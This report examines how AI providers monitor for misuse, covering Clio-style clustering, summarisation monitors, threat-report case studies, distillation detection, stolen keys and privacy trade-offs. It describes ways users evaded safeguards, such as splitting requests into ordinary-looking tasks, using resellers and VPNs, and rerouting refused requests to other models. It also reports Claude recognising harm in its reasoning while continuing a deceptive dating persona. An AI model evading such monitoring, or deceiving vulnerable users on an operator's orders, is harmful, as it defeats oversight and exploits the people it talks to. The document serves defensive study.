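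A provider that does not have to block a request immediately can look for patterns in stored conversations and leave the decision to people. Anthropic described an early system for this, Clio, in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Clio used a language model to summarise each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done. It then grouped similar summaries, titled and described each group, and arranged the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category.

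When Anthropic uses Clio to research how people use Claude, it discards groups with too few accounts so that analysts cannot recognise individuals. This rule would also hide a project run from a handful of accounts, so for safety work Anthropic switches it off and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to accounts.

In one case, Clio found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Investigators examined the accounts, concluded that they were automated and coordinated to produce search-engine spam, and removed them. Clio grouped conversations by meaning, so it could connect accounts whose wording differed too much for a simple text search to match.

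Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for misuse that Anthropic's classifiers had missed. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team looked for groups with high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. This method can uncover classifier errors without a complaint, but only where the harm is visible in the text.

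Clio finds common patterns, so it is poorly suited to detecting a single extreme case. It also leaves out trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic took no automatic action based on a suspicious group alone, since an innocent user can easily end up in one.

Brown's monitor builds on this idea by grouping requests continuously, because repeating a full analysis for each new request would be too slow. *Urania* (2025) replaces Clio's practical privacy measures with *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the published result. Differential privacy suits public statistics better than enforcement, which aims to identify particular accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

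*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a companion system to Clio that Anthropic built to examine one user in depth. It appeared two months after Clio. Claude had recently become able to operate a computer, and a request to click a button could be part of testing a website or of defrauding advertisers with thousands of false clicks. The system summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together and reports on the user's overall activity, citing the interactions that support its conclusions so that a reviewer can check those without reading everything.

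Human raters judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. The overall reports were harder to grade because they contain more interpretation. The model had instructions to report any clearly harmful use, even if it was not on its list of harms, so it flagged unlisted attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Anthropic has since used both Clio and these summaries in its misuse investigations, which it describes as a safety net for harms that its standard detection misses.

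## Provider investigations of harmful projects made of ordinary requests

Investigators at AI companies have to work out from real traffic which requests belong to the same harmful project, whereas researchers running a controlled test know this in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of what they find in *threat reports*, which describe operations they have identified and tried to stop. Several of these operations consisted largely of requests that an honest customer could have made.

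### A dating service run by AI personas

In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic describes a China-based app studio that it calls GTG-15001. The studio ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at people in the US. It advertised them as fully human, but about three in four profiles were AI personas that ran on Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, investigators found more than 4,700 personas and about 2.36 million messages, in conversations with at least 25,000 people.

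The other profiles belonged to real people. The studio recruited them as gig workers for tasks a chatbot could not do, such as making live video calls and following users on social media, so that users would believe the whole service was genuine. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time, and the worker tapped one. Messages and matches used up a quota that users paid to refill, so longer conversations could bring in more money.

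A single exchange showed little of this. The studio's standing instructions gave Claude a character to play and a sequence of conversational stages to follow. The studio also told Claude never to disclose that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. Claude then answered each user's message in character. According to Anthropic, the instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any exchange. The operator of an honest companion app, whose customers know they are talking to a machine, may also tell the model to stay in character. This service was a fraud because its advertising contradicted its instructions, and the advertising did not appear in the exchange.

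Anthropic's claim that the deception was invisible is slightly too strong. In a small number of the sampled conversations, including some in which users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in the reasoning it wrote before its reply. It continued in character anyway, so a monitor that read only the replies would have missed the warning. If one message in 10,000 had prompted such reasoning, there would have been about 236 warnings in two weeks. But they would have been scattered across the studio's many throwaway accounts, and a provider would have had to link the accounts to count them.

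Anthropic also had only part of the evidence. The studio used an image-editing model to make profile pictures, and other companies' models to suggest replies, rate faces for attractiveness and check photos. The provider of the image model would have received requests for portraits. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had noted that offenders increasingly appeared to be using several models. Even a monitor with a record of everything one provider processed could therefore miss how the requests formed a single project.

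Anthropic does not say what first led it to the studio, but it says that most of the accounts belonged to Chinese reseller networks and that its broader checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and the case study cites developer documentation on how the apps would get past app store reviews. Such documents can explain a project far better than the chat messages, although Anthropic does not say how it obtained them. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of employees, and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies.

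### Price enquiries and news articles

A second case, GTG-27006, involved a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The user used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers made for use in space, and oxygen equipment for aircrews. Typically, Claude drafted an email in English, Chinese or Russian asking a supplier for a price. The user also asked for lists of suppliers and for tender documents. Anthropic says such activity is particularly hard to identify because the requests seem "individually mundane".

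The emails resemble the letter about the supplier's new bank account. They presented the buyer as working for an unnamed research organisation, and nothing in the wording showed that this description hid the real customer.

However, the manager also made much more revealing requests, using Claude to write briefings for the bureau's director. These cited the European export controls, stated that direct supply was blocked, and described how the goods would reach Russia anyway. A classifier trained to recognise sanctions evasion could have caught one of these briefings from the response alone. Anthropic's description of the requests as mundane therefore fits the price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches, but not the briefings. A reviewer who had read a briefing would also have reason to suspect the price enquiries on the same account.

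Anthropic does not say whether the briefings exposed the manager. The manager also used a virtual private network (VPN) to hide their location and reach Claude from Russia, where Anthropic does not offer it. This may have been another clue. The company banned the account and added monitoring for attempts to open new accounts. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer had any link to the Russian state.

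In a third case, Anthropic traced one account to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that ran about 70 fake local news sites. The agency had Claude write articles and rewrite real ones, to an exact length and with three or four links to other articles. Many of the rewrites had a political slant, but opinion magazines also publish slanted articles. The stronger evidence was that the agency repeatedly had Claude rewrite the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, which an honest magazine would rarely do. A monitor could not have noticed this without comparing articles.

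The agency had registered the sites' web addresses within ten weeks and hosted the sites together, which let investigators connect them to one account. Anthropic removed the account, but by then the network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers.

In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building surveillance tools, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller, ordinary-looking tasks.

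### Biology research with two possible uses

The procurement manager wrote down a prohibited purpose. The users in three biology cases in the same report were working scientists, and Anthropic explicitly says it does not assert that they intended harm. The company's biological safety classifier let most or all of their work through.

| Project | What the requests looked like | Evidence beyond a single request | Action |
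|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Drafting a research proposal, in about an hour | A randomly generated email address; logins linked to accounts already banned | Ban |
| Atlas of animal venoms, with software to design new compounds | Research into painkillers and antidepressants | State support for the project; outside concern about weapons uses of such toxins at that location | Ban in May 2026 for use from an unsupported region |
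| Computer redesign of several toxins | Research with mostly medical aims, and quarterly progress reports | State support; instructions to keep the substances' identities vague in the reports | Ban in May 2026 for use from an unsupported region |

Anthropic designed the classifier to keep novices from obtaining information about known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were experts, and two of them were studying new compounds. The grant application proposed removing a viral gene to weaken the virus, a common aim in vaccine research. But knowing which gene makes a virus dangerous is equally useful to someone who wants to keep it dangerous or make it more so. Blocking such work would stop legitimate medical research, but allowing it could help a weapons programme.

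Anthropic argues that reading the text more carefully would not solve this, because a sophisticated user will not state a harmful purpose. Users who openly say they intend harm are often unsophisticated. A classifier that looks for stated intent may therefore be most likely to catch the people least able to carry out their plans.

The company adds that the scientists may not know the purpose themselves. Its example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive work because nobody had told them the programme's overall aim. Such a scientist could answer every question about the research honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

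From this, Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. It also wants to use information about accounts and institutions, and to keep enough data to detect misuse. The Biopreparat example supports checking institutions but weakens the case for relying on checks of individuals, since an honest scientist with a valid certificate would pass. Checks on institutions are also limited, because many legitimate laboratories have state or military funding.

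The three cases are also weak evidence about recall. Anthropic does not know whether they were misuse, so it cannot count them as missed misuse. The two bans with a stated reason were for the user's location. The instruction to keep the toxins' identities vague looks suspicious alongside the other evidence, but researchers also hide details of unpublished work from competitors.

Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Treating every account linked to such an institution as dangerous would have stopped mainly harmless research.

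### Internal reports about a campaign

In the biology cases, the purpose remained unclear despite a large amount of text. In a case OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, the users described their own operation, although most of what the operation published had little to do with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* names the operation "Dark Clark". Its operators worked from Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they controlled a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented person. The centre hired local people, who apparently did its research in good faith, unaware that they worked for a Russian operation. Much of what it published seems to have been their own work rather than AI-generated.

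Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) explains that the operators mainly used ChatGPT for office work, writing reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, so an output-based monitor looking for propaganda would have found relatively little. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, adds that the operators also had ChatGPT translate and edit material.

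The reports described the campaign's think tank and what the operators claimed to have achieved with it, so they contained evidence of an operation whose published work was largely produced elsewhere. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the reports provided information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. A classifier that searched only for content meant to deceive the public could miss such a report, because the report was meant to inform a superior. To recognise it, the classifier would also have to look for descriptions of deception.

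The operators did produce some fakes with ChatGPT. Antoniuk mentions forged documents presented as leaks and scripts for audio clips, and says some of this material appeared online. Some of the operation's false stories reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials issued denials. The denials are useful evidence because operators have an obvious reason to exaggerate their success when writing to a superior. Antoniuk does not say what first drew OpenAI's attention to the accounts. OpenAI banned them, and Bot Mutiny reports that the company shared information with the authorities.

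OpenAI rated Dark Clark as Category 5, the highest rating it had given any influence operation it disrupted. Anthropic rated the French agency's network as Category 2, apparently on the same six-step scale of how far an operation spreads. The French agency's network had thousands of AI-written articles, yet it seems to have reached far fewer people than Dark Clark, which used AI mostly for paperwork. Two cases rated by different companies cannot establish a general rule, but the amount of propaganda a model writes can be a poor guide to the harm its user causes.

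An operation before Dark Clark, "Sneer Review", also produced paperwork describing what it was doing. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes how its operators used OpenAI's tools to write a performance review detailing how they had set up and run the operation. In this case, OpenAI could check the users' description against evidence outside the chat, and it found that the network's behaviour on social media closely matched the review. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, along with criteria for scoring staff. Anthropic says most of that user's content looked as if an ordinary local journalist had written it.

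An offender who never asks a model for help with internal documents leaves no such evidence. Internal reports can reveal an operation only when the people running it trust the provider's service with their secrets, or don't realise that anyone might read them.

### Volume and risk in 832 banned accounts

Providers could look for the worst offenders among the busiest accounts or those that attempt the widest range of harmful activities. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined how well such measures work, using 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques, with a median of 16 techniques per account.

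They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three components: how threatening the user appears to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. Because the components are added and not multiplied, an account can score highly even if one is zero. For example, a person who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, not the probability that an attack will succeed.

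The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (*r* = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of its variation. Technical skill had a similar correlation, at 0.28. Because skill is part of the score's threat component, Guru and colleagues removed it from the score before calculating that correlation.

The highest-scoring case, GTG-1002, shows why the technique count can mislead. This espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, scored 100 and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users used at least as many, and several low-risk users used more. A list of techniques does not record how a user connects them. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and make decisions along the way, with little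 human involvement.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk users often look ordinary in the type and volume of techniques they use. Their results support this more strongly for volume than for type. The 54 users who used the model to help them move between computers inside a hacked network averaged 56.4 on the risk score, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique predicted risk as well. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to look for techniques associated with high scores, which would make little sense if the type of technique didn't help predict risk.

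"Ordinary" here also means ordinary among users Anthropic had already banned for cyber misuse. Of the 832 users, 560 had sought help with malware, which most customers never do. The study is therefore good evidence against ranking known offenders by how much they do, but it offers little evidence about how to find offenders whose requests look like everyone else's.

The choice of accounts could also have weakened the correlation. The sample contains only users whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If Anthropic tends to notice people who either use many techniques or do something plainly dangerous, most users in the sample with few techniques would be dangerous, and many low-risk users would be included because they used many techniques. Among all offenders, including those nobody caught, the correlation between the number of techniques and risk might be higher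 than 0.27.

The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues believe the rise partly reflects a change in behaviour, but acknowledge that Anthropic may simply have become better at finding such users.

An offender's account can also look like an innocent customer's. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was developing software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had used eight of the accounts only for ordinary freelance work, so a reviewer who opened one of those eight would have found nothing about weapons.

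### Selection in threat reports

Threat reports cannot show how common such projects are. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. A company may also leave out cases that would embarrass it or reveal how its detection works, and may favour those that support the policies it wants. The biology cases support programmes for trusted users and the retention of customers' data, both of which Anthropic was already promoting.

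Outsiders can check very little about these investigations because the companies do not publish the full conversations. In the biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, the institutions and the exact substances because identifying working scientists could expose them to harm. This is a good reason, but without those details other biologists cannot judge whether the research was as worrying as Anthropic believed.

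Influence operations are easier to check because some of their work is public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* examined the International Burke Institute, which appears to have been at the centre of another Russian operation that OpenAI exposed. The institute's website listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of it, and much of its academic work appeared to be copied. This supports OpenAI's claim that the institute was a front but cannot confirm what the operators typed into ChatGPT.

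The most serious limitation of the published cases is that they include only projects that investigators found. They prove that harmful projects can consist largely of ordinary requests, but they over-represent projects with some other weakness that exposed them. Suppose 1,000 such projects are under way, and 200 of them include a revealing document or an obvious breach of the provider's location rules. If investigators find 80% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800, they will find 160 projects with an obvious clue and 40 without one. Four in five of the published cases would then contain an obvious clue, compared with one in five of all the projects.

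The real cases fit this pattern. The dating-app studio, the procurement manager, the two toxin researchers and the Dark Clark operators all used a service from a country where the provider did not offer it. That gave the provider a reason to investigate or ban them without proving what their project was for. A dating-app studio in Ohio could give a model the same instructions without breaking any location rule. Providers sometimes find such users too, as they did with the French advertising agency, but one case is not enough to estimate how often they miss them.

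A provider may also discover a harmful project too late to stop it. Anthropic found a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, so this was not silent misuse, but the group had already test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had its own simulation software that did not depend on Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not affect the system, which ran on the agency's own computers with other models.

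## Provider investigations that relied on account and traffic records

The procurement manager and the Dark Clark operators wrote down what they were doing, but some misuse leaves no such document. The requests are ordinary, and the answers would be harmless for almost anyone to have. The harm depends on who collects the answers, how many they collect, or whom they collect them for. To find this kind of misuse, a provider has to examine account and traffic records, which also have gaps.

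### Illicit distillation

*Distillation* means training a "student" AI model to imitate the answers a stronger "teacher" model gives to a large set of questions. This takes far less time and computing power than developing the same abilities independently. AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic uses the term *illicit distillation* for collecting a teacher's answers covertly, on an industrial scale and without its owner's permission.

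Many of the collected answers solve ordinary problems in coding, data analysis or logic. The provider wants its model to write correct bug fixes, so a scan of the response finds nothing wrong. Sometimes even the requests are genuine and come from people who need the answers for their own work. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved some of the exchanges for training.

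Anthropic treats unauthorised distillation as a safety problem because the student model acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. It also has a commercial interest, since distillation helps rivals catch up cheaply. According to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models and objects only to unauthorised use.

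The largest campaign that Anthropic has measured came, it says, from operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026, an average of about 1.6 million a day. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, or roughly 860 each. Nobody types that many messages, but a coding agent can send a new request after every step, so a legitimate customer running several agents could plausibly reach the same number. Most of the other campaigns for which Anthropic has given account numbers had much lower rates:

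| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, one operation | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Alibaba, early count | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 days | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, one operation | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

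The averages are calculated as if every account was active throughout, which is unlikely when a provider keeps banning accounts, so the rates on active days were probably higher. Even so, a limit low enough to stop an account making six requests a day would also stop many ordinary customers. Moonshot's accounts would have had unusually high volume only when counted as a group.

Identifying the organisation behind a campaign did not end it. The early count of Alibaba's traffic, from a letter of 10 June seen by Reuters (2026), covers 22 April to 5 June. If that count and the total of 151 million exchanges are both right, at least 122 million exchanges took place after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign grew sharply after Anthropic identified it, or the June count missed much of the traffic. Anthropic says that when it banned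 one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

### The signals that linked the accounts

Anthropic describes its detection methods only in general terms. It uses metadata, such as the source and timing of traffic, and looks for irregular activity that connects accounts to a *proxy service*, an intermediary that passes on other people's requests. The accounts in Alibaba's first pool used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. Each of these is unremarkable in a single customer but more suspicious when thousands of accounts share it.

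Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind such a group before acting, instead of banning accounts one at a time. It also runs classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts, so it does not rely on account signals alone. When it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that do not provide it.

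The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their own list of signals on 8 September 2026, which Paganini (2026) summarises in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*. The agencies advise providers to look for shared accounts with logins from many internet addresses, use that continues around the clock, new accounts that reach their maximum use immediately, and an implausible balance between subscriptions and developer access. Paganini cautions that any one of these signals might mean nothing, and that companies whose developers share accounts could trigger false positives. The first two signals, for example, show that an account is not being used as one person would use it, but a busy office sharing an account could produce the same pattern.

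Some illicit distillation involves no suspicious account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries had logged the exchanges and sold them. The people who typed the requests may have been legitimate users, and Anthropic's traffic records could not show the sale, which was where the misuse began. SenseTime also used Claude to write the software for processing the data, so the text of its requests may have revealed more than the traffic did.

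### Responses from the accused companies

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter, and it had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper ran its own article on the accusation. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. 林 writes that after Anthropic's September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not reply to an enquiry outside office hours. Anthropic also accuses DeepSeek of forwarding its customers' requests. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US government's claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese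 AI Firms of Model Distillation*. None of these responses addresses Anthropic's specific counts.

Anthropic's evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported researchers' complaints that US officials had offered no evidence for an earlier accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic's September report gives much more detail but omits the underlying records. The US agencies named five of the same seven companies and added StepFun. This is some corroboration, though the agencies may have relied partly on the providers' data.

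China's internet regulator may provide a more independent check. It is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot let user data reach Anthropic, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven companies and had decided on no penalty by 22 September. The investigation has not proved anything yet, but the regulator could establish whether the forwarding happened because it can question the companies' staff.

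### Resellers and stolen keys

Account records describe whoever opened the account, who may not be the person using it. The grant application on orthopoxviruses, for example, came through a reseller's account. Anthropic found that the account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

A monitor that treats a reseller's account as one user may link one customer's question about viruses to another's question about laboratory equipment and flag a project that does not exist. It may also miss a real project among a dozen strangers' requests. Banning the account removes all its customers, including any who have done nothing worse than buy access from an unauthorised seller, and the customer who caused the concern can go to another reseller. Resellers also complicate attribution. Some of the accounts that carried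 Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so identifying the account was not enough to identify the company responsible.

Chinese users and firms kept their access to US models through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after the providers tightened their checks, according to a congressional report described by ASIS International, a security professionals' association. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies' advisory also describes requests sent through cloud companies and services offering many models, which obscures information about the user. The provider may then have no account signals about the person making the request.

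An *API key* is a code that lets a customer's software send requests without a person logging in. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the account records are accurate but describe the victim. Hackers whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took API keys for AI services from several organisations they had broken into. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. During that time, their requests appeared under the name of a legitimate customer, who was presumably billed for them.

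If a provider is more lenient with established customers, a thief using a customer's key benefits too. As with any stolen login, the best clue may be a change in what the account does. Attack planning would be a strange request from a shop's customer-service software, but much less strange from a security company. The text of the requests may also have contained clear signs of an attack, so the three weeks cannot be blamed entirely on a lack of account data. Anthropic does not say what exposed this key. In another case, an activist targeting European political organisations worked for a month using only stolen keys, and the activist's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' owners.

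### The chikungunya platform

Zero data retention leaves investigators without the text, rather than obscuring who the user is. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed dual-use research that would alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that could help it spread and escape immune defences. It described the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

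The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, but Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of subject and institution. It found a platform that gave access to AI models to dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform normally sent their requests through a service with zero data retention, which left no text for investigators to read.

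Anthropic says the blocked request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that it arrived another way. If it had gone through the platform, the classifier would probably still have blocked it, because automatic checks run on each exchange even under zero retention, but investigators would have had much less information. The platform's developers also used Claude to build their software, through accounts outside the zero-retention service. Those accounts gave Anthropic information about the platform and its customers that the researchers' own traffic did not.

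Zero retention therefore hampered the investigation more than it hampered the blocking. It also makes it hard to estimate how many similar platforms exist, since this one was discovered through a request that took an unusual path.

The investigation had limited effect. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, helped take down the relay network and informed governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days, and the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention. The developers also changed the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Later documents, which Claude had helped edit, showed that the chikungunya research had advanced beyond a proposal. Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude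 was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

Only eligible businesses can get zero retention, and Anthropic by default no longer allows it for its most capable models. When such a business is a platform, the provider can still see billing records and usage volume, but these describe the platform and may give no information about the researchers who use it.

Anthropic's version of the newer privacy arrangements sends flags to the customer's own staff, so a platform of this kind could receive the warnings about its own users.

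### Privacy and wrongful bans

Keeping and searching more records exposes people who have done nothing wrong. One of the Kimi customers in Anthropic's report was an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who had pasted in internal code and working login details from several firms. According to Anthropic, Moonshot caused the leak by forwarding the request. But Anthropic, a company the engineer had never chosen to deal with, also used the engineer's work in its investigation.

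US law restricts providers from reading users' communications but allows several exceptions, and companies usually rely on users' consent to a privacy policy. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that people often question whether such consent is legally sufficient. The argument from consent is even weaker for someone who accepted Moonshot's policy but not Anthropic's, although other exceptions, such as protecting the provider's own property, may apply.

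The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the US government, not by private companies, so a provider that chooses to monitor its own service does not violate it. A legal duty to keep records would be different because the government would impose it. In 1974, the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks record certain transactions, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records. De Mello Barreto argues that conversations with AI may deserve more protection than bank records because they can directly reveal intimate thoughts and relationships. Courts have extended protection to emails and mobile phone location history, even when a company holds the data.

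Voluntary monitoring could also turn into surveillance for the state. De Mello Barreto warns that, without clear legal limits, companies may hand over more than the law requires. Anthropic's report gives some support to this concern. In it, Anthropic treats the secrets that researchers "inadvertently disclose" as valuable defensive information, and says early insight could lead to action by law enforcement in the most extreme cases. Anthropic considers this a benefit of monitoring, but a scientist who believed the conversation was private might well consider it a harm.

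Account signals can also make people who value privacy look like people with something to hide. Anthropic investigated a researcher who was planning work on adapting bird flu to mammals. The researcher reached Claude through a rented US server and had an automatically generated username from a privacy-focused email provider. A journalist or dissident might do the same for good reasons. The content of the research justified the concern, but a system that acted on the account signals alone would treat all three alike.

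No provider has published a reliable count of wrongful bans, but an example shows how they can arise. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers, and a combination of signals flags 90% of the distillers' accounts and 0.1% of the others. It would flag 4,500 accounts correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so banning every flagged account immediately would remove about two innocent customers' accounts for each distiller's account.

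Suppose the provider asks each flagged customer for proof of identity and bans those who do not provide it. If 90% of the flagged distillers' accounts fail the check and 5% of the innocent customers fail or refuse it, the provider bans 4,050 distillers' accounts and about 500 innocent customers. The share of bans that are correct rises from 31% to 89%. But about 9,500 innocent people must hand over identity documents to keep their accounts, and the 500 who lose access may include those with the best reasons for staying anonymous. The benefit disappears if the distillers can supply convincing false identities, which proxy services already use to open accounts.

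According to Paganini, one of the US agencies' recommendations is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, so that they do not adapt. This would make errors harder to correct, because a wrongly suspected business would not know that it had anything to appeal. It might use the poor answers in its own products, or conclude that the model was bad and leave.

### Trusted access and limited retention

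Anthropic calls for account signals and data retention, and its biology cases give stronger evidence that these help find networks than that they help prevent dangerous answers. The classifier blocked the chikungunya application without help from stored records. In the bird flu case, classifiers confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. Stored records were much more important for discovering who else was using the platform and how it operated.

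Trusted-access programmes partly address the privacy objection by limiting identity checks to people who want especially risky capabilities. This works far better for preventing misuse in biology than for preventing distillation, because distillers want the same coding and reasoning help as everyone else. Verified accounts can also be valuable to thieves and resellers. Anthropic has seen groups try to gain access to restricted models through such programmes.

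The other main reply is to keep records only briefly. Thirty days of records would cover all three weeks in which the stolen key was used, if someone noticed within nine days of the end. Anthropic searched a period of the same length when it looked for research linked to adversarial states. Thirty days would not cover all of Alibaba's three-month campaign at once, but a provider doesn't need the text of every exchange to recognise a surge in traffic. The provider could keep counts and account links for longer than conversations, though these records can be revealing too.

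de Mello Barreto proposes several other safeguards for any monitoring that the law requires. They include compulsory deletion, independent oversight, a right for users to sue over improper access, and a ban on using the data for purposes other than preventing catastrophic harm. These restrict what people can do with the records and would leave a provider able to investigate. Another proposal, to let software scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, has a higher price. It would protect more conversations from inspection, but it would also miss harmful projects that nobody had thought to define.

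Some protection against distillation requires no information about the user. Anthropic has made Claude summarise its reasoning before responding to any user, so that stolen exchanges are less useful for training. EconoTimes reports Anthropic's early estimate that its safeguards together reduced the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, and that the classifiers blocked benign requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. A user usually loses less from a blocked request than from a closed account.

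Deletion and access controls at one company do little to stop users who move between companies, as the chikungunya platform did when it redirected requests. De Mello Barreto therefore sees a need for central reporting, so that one provider can warn others. A shared warning could stop a banned user from starting again elsewhere, but it could also spread one provider's mistake to all of them. The receiving companies would need enough evidence to judge the warning, so the provider that issued it would have to share more of the suspected user's data.

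## Cases first noticed outside the AI provider

A provider's account and traffic records cover only its own service, not a victim's computer or the files of the person doing the harm. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, outsiders who could examine such computers or files reported misuse of OpenAI's or Anthropic's services, and the company then closed the accounts or disabled access. In a fourth case, OpenAI noticed a dangerous user eight months before a mass shooting and banned the account, but the user opened another.

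### Malware that used OpenAI as a mailbox

In July 2025, Microsoft's incident response team was investigating a break-in where the intruders had been inside the victim's network for several months. Their tools included malware that Microsoft (2025) named SesameOp. Its operators sent it commands through the Assistants API, an interface developers could use to build custom agents on OpenAI's models.

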